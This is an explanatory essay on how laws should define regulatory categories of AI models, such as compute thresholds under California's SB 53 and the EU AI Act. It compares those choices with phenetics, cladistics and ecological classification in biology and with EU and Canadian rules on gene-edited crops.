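# What Principles Should Define Regulatory Categories of AI Systems

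## What does a regulatory category of AI have to do?

A regulatory category is a class defined in law whose membership carries legal duties. In AI law, the members may be models, products or companies. Examples are the "general-purpose AI model" and "high-risk system" in the European Union's AI Act, and the "frontier model" in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025). Legislatures can draw such categories by how a developer made a model, which earlier model it descends from, what it can do, what people use it for, or who built it. Biologists had a similar argument over whether to group organisms by ancestry, observable traits or ecological role.

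Legal duties begin abruptly at the boundary of a regulatory category. According to a summary in the National Law Review, SB 53 requires a company that has trained a frontier model to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified one, and reserves the most demanding duties for companies whose revenue, including that of affiliates, passed $500 million in the previous year. A company whose model falls just short of the definition owes none of these duties, however similar its product. Leaving "frontier model" undefined would be worse. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that companies would then either overcomply out of caution or undercomply by accident and be punished for it, and that everyone would pay for the litigation over scope.

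### The basic terms

An AI model is a network defined by a large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts until the network does its tasks well. A system is a product or service built around one or more models, such as a chatbot with its interface and filters. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and concluded that neither term has a clear, consistent definition, even though the EU AI Act assigns different obligations depending on which term applies. A developer (the nearest EU term is "provider") trains a model, and a deployer, such as a hospital or bank, puts a system to use.

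A foundation model is a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on much less data, to adapt it to a task or style. Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. Both techniques can produce a capable model from a training run that itself uses little compute.

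### Target and proxy

Lawmakers who write about frontier models have mass casualties and billion-dollar damage in mind, as the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The category therefore targets the ability to cause such harm. Regulators cannot observe that ability directly, so the law tests a proxy, a property that is easier to measure. Training compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that nested proxies are especially likely to stop serving their original purpose.

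*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, collects several examples from older technology law. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was meant to collect royalties on equipment that makes digital copies of music. Congress had digital tape recorders in mind, and the Act's definition of a "digital musical recording" left out anything stored on a computer hard drive. A federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the Rio, an early mp3 player that copied its files from a computer. The statute was obsolete less than six years after it passed. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, by contrast, was too broad. It criminalizes accessing a computer "without authorization", and a literal reading covers people who share a password with a partner or look at social media at work. Prosecutors brought several cases over breaches of website terms or workplace computer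 rules before courts narrowed the phrase.

### The two errors, with numbers

A test is over-inclusive when it catches cases that lack the target property and under-inclusive when it misses cases that have it. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a legal test flags 20 models, 7 of which are dangerous. The test is over-inclusive because it catches 13 models that are not dangerous, and under-inclusive because it misses 3 that are.

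Over-inclusion then comes to 13 models, which is 65% of the models the test flags but only about 14% of the 90 harmless ones. Under-inclusion comes to 3 models, or 30% of the dangerous ones. Opponents of the law can cite the 65% and supporters the 14%, and both figures are accurate. If the error rates stay the same, the share of flagged models that are harmless rises as dangerous models become rarer. With 10 dangerous models among 1,000, the test would flag 143 harmless models and the same 7 dangerous ones.

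Moving the line reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the test is a score. If the legislature lowers the line until 40 models are above it, the test might now catch 9 of the dangerous ones. If the legislature raises the line until only 8 models are above it, the test might catch 5. To compare the three positions, we can give each error a weight. Suppose each missed dangerous model causes society 100 units of expected harm that the duty would have prevented. Suppose also that the duty burdens the developer of a harmless model by 1 unit if it is a short disclosure, and by 40 units if it is a licence with months of outside testing.

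| Models flagged | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models caught | Total cost, light duty | Total cost, heavy duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 31 | 131 | 1,340 |
| 20 | 3 | 13 | 313 | 820 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 503 | 620 |

The widest category minimizes total loss under the light duty, while the narrowest does so under the heavy duty. Going from 20 flagged models to 40 brings in 2 more dangerous models and 18 more harmless ones, so it is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model causes more than nine times the loss of imposing the duty on a harmless one. This calculation is simplified, because a heavier duty would normally prevent more harm, which favors a wider category. And 100 units may greatly understate the loss from missing a model that could help kill thousands of people.

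A category boundary that suits one duty may not suit another, and California may soon face this problem. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on the law's first year from a research centre on AI governance, describes the law as a way of generating evidence for later policy. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom unveiled an expert panel's recommendations on catastrophic risk and promoted a "kill switch" for dangerous releases, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to mandatory safety standards. If those standards apply to the existing category, a boundary that legislators drew mainly for disclosure will also determine who must meet much heavier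 duties.

Drafters can also guard against one error at the expense of the other by how they join two tests. The May 2024 version of California's earlier bill, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP *or* with enough compute that they could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The second test widened the category so that it would still cover capable models as training became more efficient. After protests that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version, which Newsom vetoed, required more than 10^26 FLOP *and* a training cost above $100 million. Requiring both narrowed the category, so that models would drop out of it as computing got cheaper.

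It is often better to leave a regulatory threshold unchanged. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, complain that debates get stuck on whether a threshold burdens some class of company too much, when other tools would relieve those companies more directly. A legislature could exempt small businesses outright, or require reports from them but not evaluations. It could also lift some duties for a model once months of deployment have shown that it does not materially contribute to the risk in question.

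### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while an instruction to drive safely is a standard. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer 1991) gives the classic account of the difference. It defines a rule as an entrenched generalization, meaning that it applies even where following it gives the wrong result, judged by the rule's own purpose. Some fifteen-year-olds drive responsibly and some adults do not, but a minimum driving age of sixteen applies regardless. A decision-maker who treats the age as a rule of thumb, and considers whether the particular driver is responsible, can correct both errors. But that decision-maker then has much more power, and nobody can be sure of the outcome beforehand.

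Schauer also notes that letting a well-behaved guide dog into a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign seems modest, while extending the sign to bears and pigs asserts more authority, since perhaps whoever wrote it meant to exclude only dogs. Schauer adds that this depends on which mistaken use of official power one fears more. In practice, an AI regulator will find it easier to exempt a harmless model above the line than to cover a dangerous one below it, unless the statute expressly grants that power. That is some reason to set a bright line low and pair it with exemptions.

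Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice between rules and standards as a matter of cost and timing. Lawmakers set a rule's content before people act, whereas a standard gets its content afterwards, when someone judges what they did. Rules generally cost more to write, but standards cost more to use, both for people working out what the law requires and for the official or court applying it later. People are also more likely to comply with a rule when they can find out cheaply how it applies to their plans. Kaplow separates this choice from the question of simplicity, since a rule can be intricate and a standard can be a single word.

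For frontier models, Kaplow's costs give reasons for both a standard and a rule. Only a handful of companies train such models, so regulators can afford to judge each case individually under a standard. But a developer has to commit large sums to a training run before there is a model to judge, and a rule would tell it its duties first. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, used both forms. Its main definition was a standard, based on "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health. For reporting duties, it added a rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations, to apply until the Department of Commerce wrote something more detailed.

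### Four things a threshold can measure

Most bright lines in AI law are thresholds, fixed values of some quantity above which the law imposes more obligations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, sorts thresholds by whether the quantity measures the developer, the cost of making the model, the model itself or its impact. It recommends that, by default, the quantity should match the purpose of the law. A law meant to shelter start-ups can use the number of employees or revenue, while one meant to prevent misuse should use models' scores on tests of the dangerous ability.

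They are least supportive of developer-level thresholds, at least generic ones based on measures such as headcount. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small firm can build a hugely influential model, and even Anthropic and OpenAI may look small by conventional measures. Yet these thresholds would cover a large manufacturer that is only experimenting with AI.

They argue that cost-level thresholds, especially training compute, should not be used alone. Developers can estimate compute before they start training, and there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring it. But compute predicts risk poorly, partly because it doesn't account for how widely a model spreads. They would use it, if at all, as an easy first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Arnold and Bernardo view compute more favorably because they find that it still correlates strongly with advanced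 capabilities, but they too would pair it with capability tests.

Model-level thresholds use test results, such as a model's score at finding software vulnerabilities. Impact-level thresholds use reach. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, puts extra scrutiny on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Bommasani and colleagues call both kinds of threshold promising for safety policy, because they are closest to the harm, but hard to put into practice. It is unclear which evaluations to trust, and a developer that releases its model openly may not know who uses it.

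SB 53, passed a few months later, defines a frontier model by compute alone and identifies large developers by revenue. The report had the most doubts about these two types of threshold. But the revenue test applies only to companies that have already met the compute test, so it does not cover the experimenting manufacturer.

### California's criteria for changing its mind

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists five things the department must consider.

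A regulatory category should first align with similar thresholds in international standards and federal law. Companies sell the same model in many jurisdictions, and each different definition requires them to determine again whether the model is covered and perhaps to meet another set of duties. California must follow a federal definition so far as it fits the purposes of the state's own law, but there is little to follow yet. *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, notes that the EU, California and New York regulate the development of frontier models and the federal government does not. Aligning with the EU would cover more models, since the EU presumes systemic risk from 10^25 FLOP of training compute, a tenth of California's threshold.

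Second, the department should seek input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. Developers know things about training that a state agency does not, and small or open-source developers may bear costs that officials have not considered. But the department should not expect agreement. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, finds researchers split between those who favour compute thresholds if they are done well, those who would avoid them, and those who accept them only when combined with closer measures of risk.

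The other three criteria are practical, and they closely match considerations in the California Report. A person should be able to tell before training or deploying a model whether the definition will apply, because some duties, such as those on handling training data, make no sense afterward. The determination should be simple, since disputes over how to measure something can stall a law. Outsiders should also be able to verify it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI law in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were in scope, which led to widespread "null compliance."

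These aims conflict. Training compute can be determined early, but outsiders can check it only with access to the computing facilities' records. Outsiders can rerun capability tests, but there are no results until the model exists, and data on users come later still. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities. If Congress agreed, alignment with the federal definition would favour capability tests in California, while early determination and simplicity would still favour compute.

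Annual revenue would do quite well on all three practical criteria even though it is almost no guide to danger, so the list has a gap. Arnold and Bernardo had urged the working group to add "risk-tracking", meaning how closely the proxy correlates with the risk, along with resilience to circumvention, clarity and flexibility. None of the statute's five criteria covers risk-tracking or circumvention. The section aims its definitions at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and developers who are "well-resourced", but a model can be dangerous without being new or expensive. The Legislature acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and it left them to future legislation.

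## What did biologists learn from arguing about how to classify?

Biologists have worked for much longer than legislators on the question of which property should decide what belongs in a group. Fraix-Burnet and Girard (2016) recount in *Concepts of Classification and Taxonomy. Phylogenetic Classification* that until the eighteenth century nearly every naturalist chose their own criterion. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) then convinced many biologists that species share ancestors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phylogenetic Inference*, this immediately raised the question of how a family tree of species should relate to the groups that biologists name. Biologists still disagree about parts of this question, but they argued over it most sharply between the 1950s and the 1980s.

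### Four animals, sorted four ways

We can score a lizard, a crocodile, a bird and a bat on seven traits. Two of these are having beta-keratin, a stiff protein found in scales, claws and feathers, and having a gizzard, a muscular part of the stomach that grinds food.

| Trait | Lizard | Crocodile | Bird | Bat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-blooded | no | no | yes | yes |
| Flies | no | no | yes | yes |
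| Insulating coat | no | no | yes | yes |
| Lays eggs | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Has teeth | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Has a gizzard | no | yes | yes | no |
| Makes beta-keratin | yes | yes | yes | no |

Robert Sokal and Peter Sneath championed phenetics, which groups organisms by overall similarity. A pheneticist scores as many traits as possible, usually dozens, weights them equally, and counts how many each pair of animals agrees on. Here the lizard and crocodile agree on six traits out of seven, so they form the first cluster. The bird agrees with the bat on three traits, but with the lizard on two and the crocodile on three, an average of 2.5. So the bird joins the bat, giving one group of cold-blooded animals and one of warm-blooded fliers.

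Now suppose the pheneticist replaces "insulating coat" with two traits, feathers and hair. Out of eight traits, the bird now matches the lizard on three, the crocodile on four, and the bat on only two. The pheneticist therefore groups the bird with the lizard and crocodile and leaves the bat on its own, even though only the description of the animals' coats has changed.

Cladistics groups organisms by descent. Its founder, the German entomologist Willi Hennig, published the method in 1950, but it spread widely only after an English translation appeared in 1966. Cladists accept only shared *derived* traits as evidence, meaning new traits that arose in a common ancestor and passed to its descendants. To find them, a cladist can compare the four animals with a more distant relative, such as a frog. Frogs lay eggs and have teeth, so the four animals probably inherited these traits from a much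 older ancestor, and sharing them isn't evidence of close kinship. The bat's loss of egg-laying and the bird's loss of teeth don't help either, because each occurs in only one of the four.

The cladist then looks more closely at the wings and coats. A bird's wing is an arm with feathers along it, while a bat's wing is skin stretched between very long fingers. Feathers and hair also differ in structure, so the cladist counts the two kinds of wing, and the two kinds of coat, as separate novelties. That leaves three informative traits. The gizzard links the crocodile and bird, beta-keratin links those two with the lizard, and warm blood links the bird and bat.

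No tree explains all three traits with only one change each, so the cladist looks for the tree that needs the fewest changes. If the bat's line split off first and the lizard's next, leaving the crocodile and bird as closest relatives, the traits need four changes: one for the gizzard, one for beta-keratin, and two for warm blood, which must have evolved twice. Every other tree needs at least five. DNA evidence supports the same tree, so the crocodile is more closely related to the bird than to the lizard it resembles.

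A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, and cladists recognize only clades as groups. The smallest clade that contains crocodiles and birds also contains the extinct dinosaurs. Reptiles in the everyday sense are not a clade, because they include lizards and crocodiles but not birds. They are a grade, a group defined by a shared level of complexity or organization, regardless of descent.

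Evolutionary taxonomists, including Ernst Mayr and George Gaylord Simpson, wanted to keep such grades. They could accept the cladist's tree, but they also considered how far each branch had changed. In their view, birds had changed so much that they deserved their own class, while crocodiles could stay with the lizards. The bat went with the mammals under either approach.

Ecologists often sort species by role instead of ancestry. A swallow and an insect-eating bat belong to the same guild, a set of species that use the same resource in a similar way, because both catch insects in flight. An ostrich belongs to the same clade as the swallow but not to its guild. Ecologists also sort organisms into functional groups based on what they do in an ecosystem, such as decomposing dead matter.

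In 1976, Leigh Van Valen made ecological role part of the definition of a species. Under this definition, a species is a lineage that occupies its own adaptive zone, which is roughly its own way of getting food and other resources. Van Valen was thinking of oaks, which interbreed freely. A bur oak in Ithaca, New York, may be more likely to pass genes to nearby swamp white oaks than to bur oaks in Indiana, yet the two kinds stay distinct. The definition still requires shared descent, so swallows and bats would not count as one species, however similar their diets.

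### What the schools argued about

Pheneticists gave traits equal weight because they saw no logical reason to favour one over another. But the two results for the bird show that equal weighting still requires judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as one trait, and splitting a trait in two doubles its weight. Using more traits reduces the effect of any single decision, but it doesn't help if the list as a whole favours one classification.

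Cladists face a version of the same problem. If our cladist had counted flight and an insulating coat as single novelties shared by the bird and the bat, the tree with the fewest changes would have wrongly paired those two animals. Critics called the method circular, since a biologist seems to need the tree to decide which traits are really the same, and needs the traits to build the tree. Defenders reply that anatomy gives some independent evidence, as with the two kinds of wing, and that they treat every tree as a hypothesis that further traits may overturn. This is a good reply when there are many other traits to check.

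The wings are an example of convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar features. Convergence is a serious problem for phenetics because an overall similarity score counts convergent features the same as inherited ones. Shared old traits can also produce wrong groupings. In 1990 Charles Sibley and colleagues published a classification of birds based on overall similarity of DNA. Later work confirmed some of its groups but rejected others, including a large group of songbirds that resembled each other mainly because they had all kept ancestral features.

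Van Valen (1978), in *Why not to be a cladist*, thought that reversal, in which a trait evolves back to an earlier condition, was a bigger problem for Hennig's method than convergence. A reversed trait can make a recent branch look like an old one. Van Valen's best example was the fossil fish of the Snake River in Idaho. A large lake there lasted for several million years, and some fish evolved into the most derived species of their genera before sediment filled the lake.

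Cladists also argued that their groups were more scientific. Wiley (1975) applied the philosopher Karl Popper's standard that a scientific theory must be testable. Wiley argued that a claim about genealogy meets this standard because new traits can count against it. Evolutionary taxonomy fails because it mixes genealogy with a judgement about how much change justifies a separate group. No observation could refute the view that birds are different enough from crocodiles to form their own class. This objection is strong if a classification is supposed to state a scientific finding, but much weaker if it is supposed to be convenient.

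Both sides also claimed that their groups were better for prediction, but which group predicts better depends on what one wants to predict. A zookeeper who knows only that an animal is a "reptile" in the everyday sense can guess that its enclosure needs heating. That guess is right for the lizard and the crocodile but would be wrong for the bird, so here the grade predicts better than the clade. Crocodiles and birds both guard their nests, however, so a palaeontologist who groups them with dinosaurs can infer that dinosaurs probably did too. Fossils of dinosaurs sitting on their eggs support this inference, which the everyday category "reptile" gives no reason to make.

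Names for grades were more stable than names for clades, because a cladist has to redraw groups whenever the tree changes. For example, anatomists long placed turtles outside the group that contains lizards, crocodiles and birds, but most molecular evidence indicates that turtles are more closely related to crocodiles and birds than lizards are. Strict use of clades also produces some strange results. If "fish" had to name a clade, it would include humans. Cladists could answer that a name should change when biologists learn something new about evolutionary history, and that phenetic groups can change merely because someone scored different traits.

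Classification is even harder when genes move between lineages. Microbes often pick up genetic material from neighbours as well as from parents. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* explains, different parts of a microbe's genome then have different histories, so microbiologists get different classifications depending on which genes they use. One of their species concepts, the "phylo-phenetic" concept, combines ancestry with similarity to give stable groups for medical and laboratory work. A doctor treating an infection may find stable groups more useful than groups that exactly reflect ancestry.

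Cladistics nevertheless prevailed in scientific classification. Cheap DNA sequencing gave cladists far more data from the 1990s on, and computers let them compare large numbers of possible trees. Cladists also had a better question, because organisms have an actual history of descent and biologists who disagree about a tree can look for more evidence of it. There may be no further evidence to find when they disagree about how to measure overall similarity. Pheneticists' methods survive as tools. Neighbor-joining, for example, quickly approximates descent by building a tree from a table of distances.

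Ecologists still use functional groups because they often ask questions they can't answer from ancestry. If a pesticide kills most flying insects in a valley, swallows and bats will both go hungry, while the swallow's seed-eating relatives may be fine.

### Is there one correct way to classify?

The schools argued mostly about larger groups, but the same problem arises for species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts more than twenty definitions of "species" in the biological literature. The biological species concept requires members to interbreed and produce fertile offspring, the phylogenetic concept requires a unique shared ancestry, and the ecological concept requires a distinct niche. Monists think one definition is correct, even if biologists haven't found it yet, while pluralists think several are legitimate.

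Pluralists think biologists need more than one definition of species. If species are defined by interbreeding, for example, organisms that reproduce asexually, which are most of life, form no species at all. Philip Kitcher proposed that different definitions serve different explanations. A biologist explaining how genes and development produce an animal's stripes can group animals by shared structure, but one explaining why the stripes evolved has to group them by lineage. John Dupré went further and accepted groupings that matter outside biology, such as those cooks use. Marc Ereshefsky accepted only lineages as species, but held that interbreeding, ancestry and ecological pressures pick out different kinds of lineage. All three based their pluralism on the complexity of the living world, so they didn't expect better data to lead to a single definition.

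Critics objected that pluralism lets anything count as a species. Pluralists replied that a definition must still meet standards, such as being consistent and resting on assumptions that biologists can test. For example, they can test whether interbreeding holds a lineage together. These standards rule out frivolous definitions, but they may still allow two good ones that classify the same organism differently.

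Kevin de Queiroz proposed reconciling the definitions by treating every species as a separately evolving lineage, and interbreeding or a distinct niche only as evidence of where one lineage ends and another begins. The lineage is then like a target, and the other criteria are like proxies for it. If he is right, the rival camps agree on the target and are arguing about proxies. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that many of them disagree about the target. A biologist who denies that asexual organisms form species, for example, is making a claim about what a species is. Disputes over AI categories can be ambiguous in the same way. Two legislators who argue about a compute threshold may disagree about how well compute predicts danger, or one may be worried about bioweapons and the other about discrimination in hiring, in which case better measurements won't settle their disagreement.

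Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds explains why some groups support predictions even though no single trait defines them. Boyd holds that a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. In dogs, interbreeding, shared development and a shared environment do this. Most dogs have four legs and two eyes, so someone who hears that Lizzy is a dog can predict how many legs she has with better than chance accuracy, though a dog that loses a leg is still a dog.

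Two objections to Boyd's theory matter for any category built this way. First, members of a species can differ in stable ways, as males and females or caterpillars and butterflies do, and a theory designed to explain similarity is less able to explain lasting differences. Second, the mechanisms that keep members similar vary from place to place and over time. Most systematists would say that common lineage makes such varied organisms one species, whereas Boyd ultimately relies on similarity. So his theory explains well why a category is useful for prediction, but less well where its boundary should lie.

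### From animals to AI models

Researchers have used biologists' methods outside biology. Fraix-Burnet and Girard describe nearly fifteen years of "astrocladistics", which applies cladistics to galaxies and star clusters. AI models suit cladistics better than galaxies do, because developers make new models from old ones. Each fine-tuned model has a single parent, so repeated fine-tuning produces a branching tree, but merging the parameters of several models does not, as *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out.

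*LLM DNA* (2025) built a family tree of language models without using their release dates. It measured how differently the models behave, then applied neighbor-joining to those distances. The tree generally matched the known history, including the change from Meta's Llama 2 to Llama 3. This phenetic method can estimate descent as long as related models behave more alike than unrelated ones.

That condition can fail. *PhyloLM* (2024) treated sets of prompts as "genes" and compared how models responded to them. Its tree for models that simply continue a text covered 111 open models and 14 from OpenAI. Most families formed clear clusters, but OpenAI's GPT-3, Meta's OPT and some of the Falcon models from Abu Dhabi overlapped more than the others. Three separate organizations trained these models, so the overlap looks more like convergence than descent, perhaps because the models learned from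 similar text. An official who used such a tree to identify derivatives might wrongly list OPT as a relative of GPT-3.

Other authors borrow biology's vocabulary more loosely. Shadbolt's *From So Simple a Beginning* reviews the history and methods of AI under the subtitle "Species of Artificial Intelligence". O'Rourke's *Taxonomic Identification of Cognitive Architectures* proposes a taxonomy of AI architectures and criticizes policy frameworks for using broad categories that don't distinguish between tools, collectives and integrated systems. The comparison between the schools of systematics and the tests in AI law is original to this reference.

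Suppose a company trains model A, which is very good at breaking into computer systems and works as a coding assistant. A second company fine-tunes A into model B, which screens job applicants and has lost the hacking ability. A third company trains model C from scratch. C is as good at hacking as A, and employers use it to screen job applicants.

A lineage-based definition covers a model because it descends from another, so it groups A with B. A capability-based definition relies on what tests show a model can do, so it groups A with C if the tests are about hacking. This is the counterpart of classifying by trait, although a regulator would choose a few traits for their danger and would not add up overall similarity. A use-based definition, the counterpart of the ecologist's guild, depends on the purpose or setting in which people use a system, so it groups B with C.

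Each of these groups suits a different duty. A duty to guard against cyberattacks should cover A and C, while a duty to check for discrimination in hiring should cover B and C. If A's training data turns out to contain a hidden flaw, a duty to warn customers should cover A and B, because B may have inherited the flaw. A law that used one grouping for all three duties would cover the wrong systems for two of them. This is the pluralist conclusion applied to legal duties, and it still allows some groupings to be better than others, since for each duty two of the three are clearly worse.

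Classifying by descent also has the same strengths and weaknesses here as in biology. Michael Ghiselin and David Hull argued that a species is a single historical thing, and that an organism belongs to it by being part of its lineage, regardless of the organism's traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a family, where a friend who looks just like someone's son is still not a member. Membership by descent is therefore hard to lose and can't be gained by resemblance. In a law about hacking, a lineage test would wrongly cover B, which has lost the ability, and miss C, which has it from another source.

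Training compute does not fit neatly into any of these types. It describes how a developer produced a model, so using it is a bit like classifying animals by how much food they ate before adulthood. That would separate elephants from mice quite well, but it would not describe their ancestry, abilities or place in an ecosystem. If A took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and C, because of better methods, took 5 × 10^25, a threshold of 10^26 covers A but not C. Whether it covers B depends on whether the law counts the operations that went into A, and counting them would make the category depend partly on descent.

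Boyd's theory offers the best philosophical defence of compute thresholds. Large training runs on broad data tend to produce many abilities together, such as coding, translation and scientific reasoning. If compute is part of the mechanism that keeps these abilities together, then a model's high training compute is evidence that it has others nobody has tested yet. But Boyd's critics would point out that the mechanism can change. When developers find ways to get the same abilities from less compute, models below the threshold can have them too.

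In the ordinary sense, a "frontier" model is one of the most capable of its day, which makes the category a grade. Companies reach that level with separately trained models, much as birds and mammals evolved warm-bloodedness independently. A cladist would reject such a group, but a legislator can still use it, because a duty to prevent dangerous uses of an ability has the same purpose however a model acquired that ability. Unlike warm-bloodedness, though, frontier status depends on comparison with others, so a model loses it once enough better models appear, even if its own abilities haven't changed. A law that followed the ordinary meaning would therefore lift duties on models that had become no safer. SB 53's fixed threshold avoids this, but it covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier.

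### Where the comparison stops

*Natural kinds in evolution and systematics* treats the aims behind a way of grouping things, and how well the grouping meets them, as at least as important as the metaphysical question of which groups are natural kinds. Lawmakers can easily adopt that approach, but they classify things to impose a duty, whereas scientists do so mainly to explain and predict. A group of models could therefore be a good natural kind and still be a poor legal category, because nobody can identify its members before release or because the duty would achieve nothing when applied to half of them.

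Biologists face this difference when classifying a population as a species has legal and financial consequences. Phylogenetic definitions recognize considerably more species than the interbreeding definition does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some biologists prefer the interbreeding definition for conservation because money for protecting species is limited, and a longer list would leave too little for each. Limited funding is a reasonable basis for choosing a definition in a conservation statute, but it isn't evidence about evolution. Likewise, a regulator with twenty inspectors can reasonably prefer a category that covers ten developers to one that covers two hundred, as long as it doesn't treat the shorter list as evidence of which models are dangerous.

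Legal categories also need sharper boundaries than natural ones. Hull observed that new species usually form so gradually that no principled point separates one from the next. Biologists can leave such cases vague, but a developer that updates its model every few weeks needs to know which update, if any, counts as a new model with new duties. The law has to draw that line even if nothing in the model's development marks where it should go.

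Another difference, identified by the philosopher Ian Hacking, is that people can learn how they have been classified and change in response. Hacking called such classifications "interactive kinds". In one of his main examples, patients diagnosed with multiple personality learned how such patients were expected to behave, some came to behave that way, and doctors then revised their description of the condition. Quarks are an "indifferent" kind, because calling something a quark does not change it.

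The four animals do not change in response to how biologists classify them, but AI developers can respond to a statute. They can plan a training run to finish just below a threshold, train a model to do badly on the test that would bring it into a category, or describe a hiring tool as a general assistant. Legislators may then redraw the category, and developers may respond again. Ancestry is harder to alter, because a company cannot change after the fact which model it started from. But the company can choose not to disclose it, and a regulator would then have to infer descent from behaviour and might mistake convergence for shared ancestry.

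## How have laws on crops, drugs and medical devices made the same choice?

Lawmakers in other fields have tried most of the options open to AI law, in some cases for decades. The EU classifies genetically modified crops mainly by how breeders made them, while Canada looks mainly at the plant's traits. Drug laws have classified substances by name, by chemical structure, and by effect on the mind. The United States allows many medical devices onto the market because they resemble an earlier device.

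### Crops: method or trait

Breeders have several ways to change a plant's DNA besides crossing it with another plant. Since the 1930s they have exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, then kept the few useful plants. In transgenesis, they insert DNA from a species that the plant cannot breed with. Gene editing, the newest method, changes DNA at a chosen place and often leaves no foreign DNA behind.

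EU Directive 2001/18 defines a genetically modified organism (GMO) as an organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally. Anyone who wants to sell a GMO must get an authorisation based on a risk assessment, then label and monitor it. The directive exempts organisms produced by random mutation with radiation or chemicals. *Development of Wheat With Hypoimmunogenic Gluten Obstructed by the Gene Editing Policy* reports that over 3,200 commercial crop varieties were bred that way, and that each such plant also carries many mutations the breeder did not want.

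A French farmers' union and eight other associations went to court over which techniques this exemption covers. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited it to those with a long safety record (Case C-528/16, summarized in *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs*, 2018). Plants made with newer techniques, including gene editing, therefore needed authorisation. The court reasoned that these techniques can have the same effects as inserting a foreign gene and produce new varieties far faster than older techniques do. It concluded that exempting them would go against the precautionary principle, on which the directive is based.

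So the court treated the method as a proxy for risk, and critics think it is a bad one. *Regulation of gene-edited plants in Europe* points out that gene editing causes few or no unintended mutations, while the exempt methods cause thousands. The court's argument about speed is stronger than its critics allow, because a method that is safer per plant can still produce more harmful plants in total if it makes plants fast enough. That is a reason to monitor the method as a whole, but it doesn't show that an edited plant is more dangerous than a plant with the same DNA made with radiation.

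A canola from the company Cibus tolerates a herbicide because of a single-letter change to the DNA of each of two genes. Cibus got one of these mutations from a canola already on the market. The other arose in its laboratory, and Canadian agencies describe its origin differently. Health Canada's *Novel Food Information* describes a gene-editing technique in which a short piece of DNA directs the mutation. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's decision on the plant (CFIA (2013)) attributes the mutation to spontaneous variation while the cells were growing in tissue culture. The editing technique also requires tissue culture.

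In the EU, the plant would be a GMO and need authorisation if editing caused the mutation, but it would be exempt if a breeder had obtained the same mutation with radiation. In 2020 a group of researchers published a DNA test that they said could identify the edited canola, and campaigners asked regulators to use it on imports. Weidner, Edelmann and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of the Real-Time PCR Method Claiming to be Specific for Detection*, tried the test in three official laboratories. It also detected canola in which the same mutation had arisen spontaneously, and it sometimes reacted to unmodified canola and to wild radish. A more accurate test would not settle the plant's legal status because, as the German regulator BVL (2020) explained, a test can find the mutation but can't prove in court how it arose. An inspector would have to rely on the developer's records.

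Canada did not have to settle the question, because CFIA regulates "plants with novel traits" regardless of how breeders introduced the trait. These are plants with an intentionally introduced trait that is new to the species and could affect the environment or human health. The agency therefore assessed the canola for its herbicide tolerance, asking whether it might become a weed, pass its genes to wild relatives or harm other organisms. It approved the plant, with a plan to keep weeds from becoming resistant. By 2023, CFIA had assessed over 90 herbicide-tolerant plants, including over 25 bred conventionally (CFIA, 2023). A rule like the EU's would have missed the conventionally bred plants, although farmers use them with the same herbicides and face the same problem with weeds.

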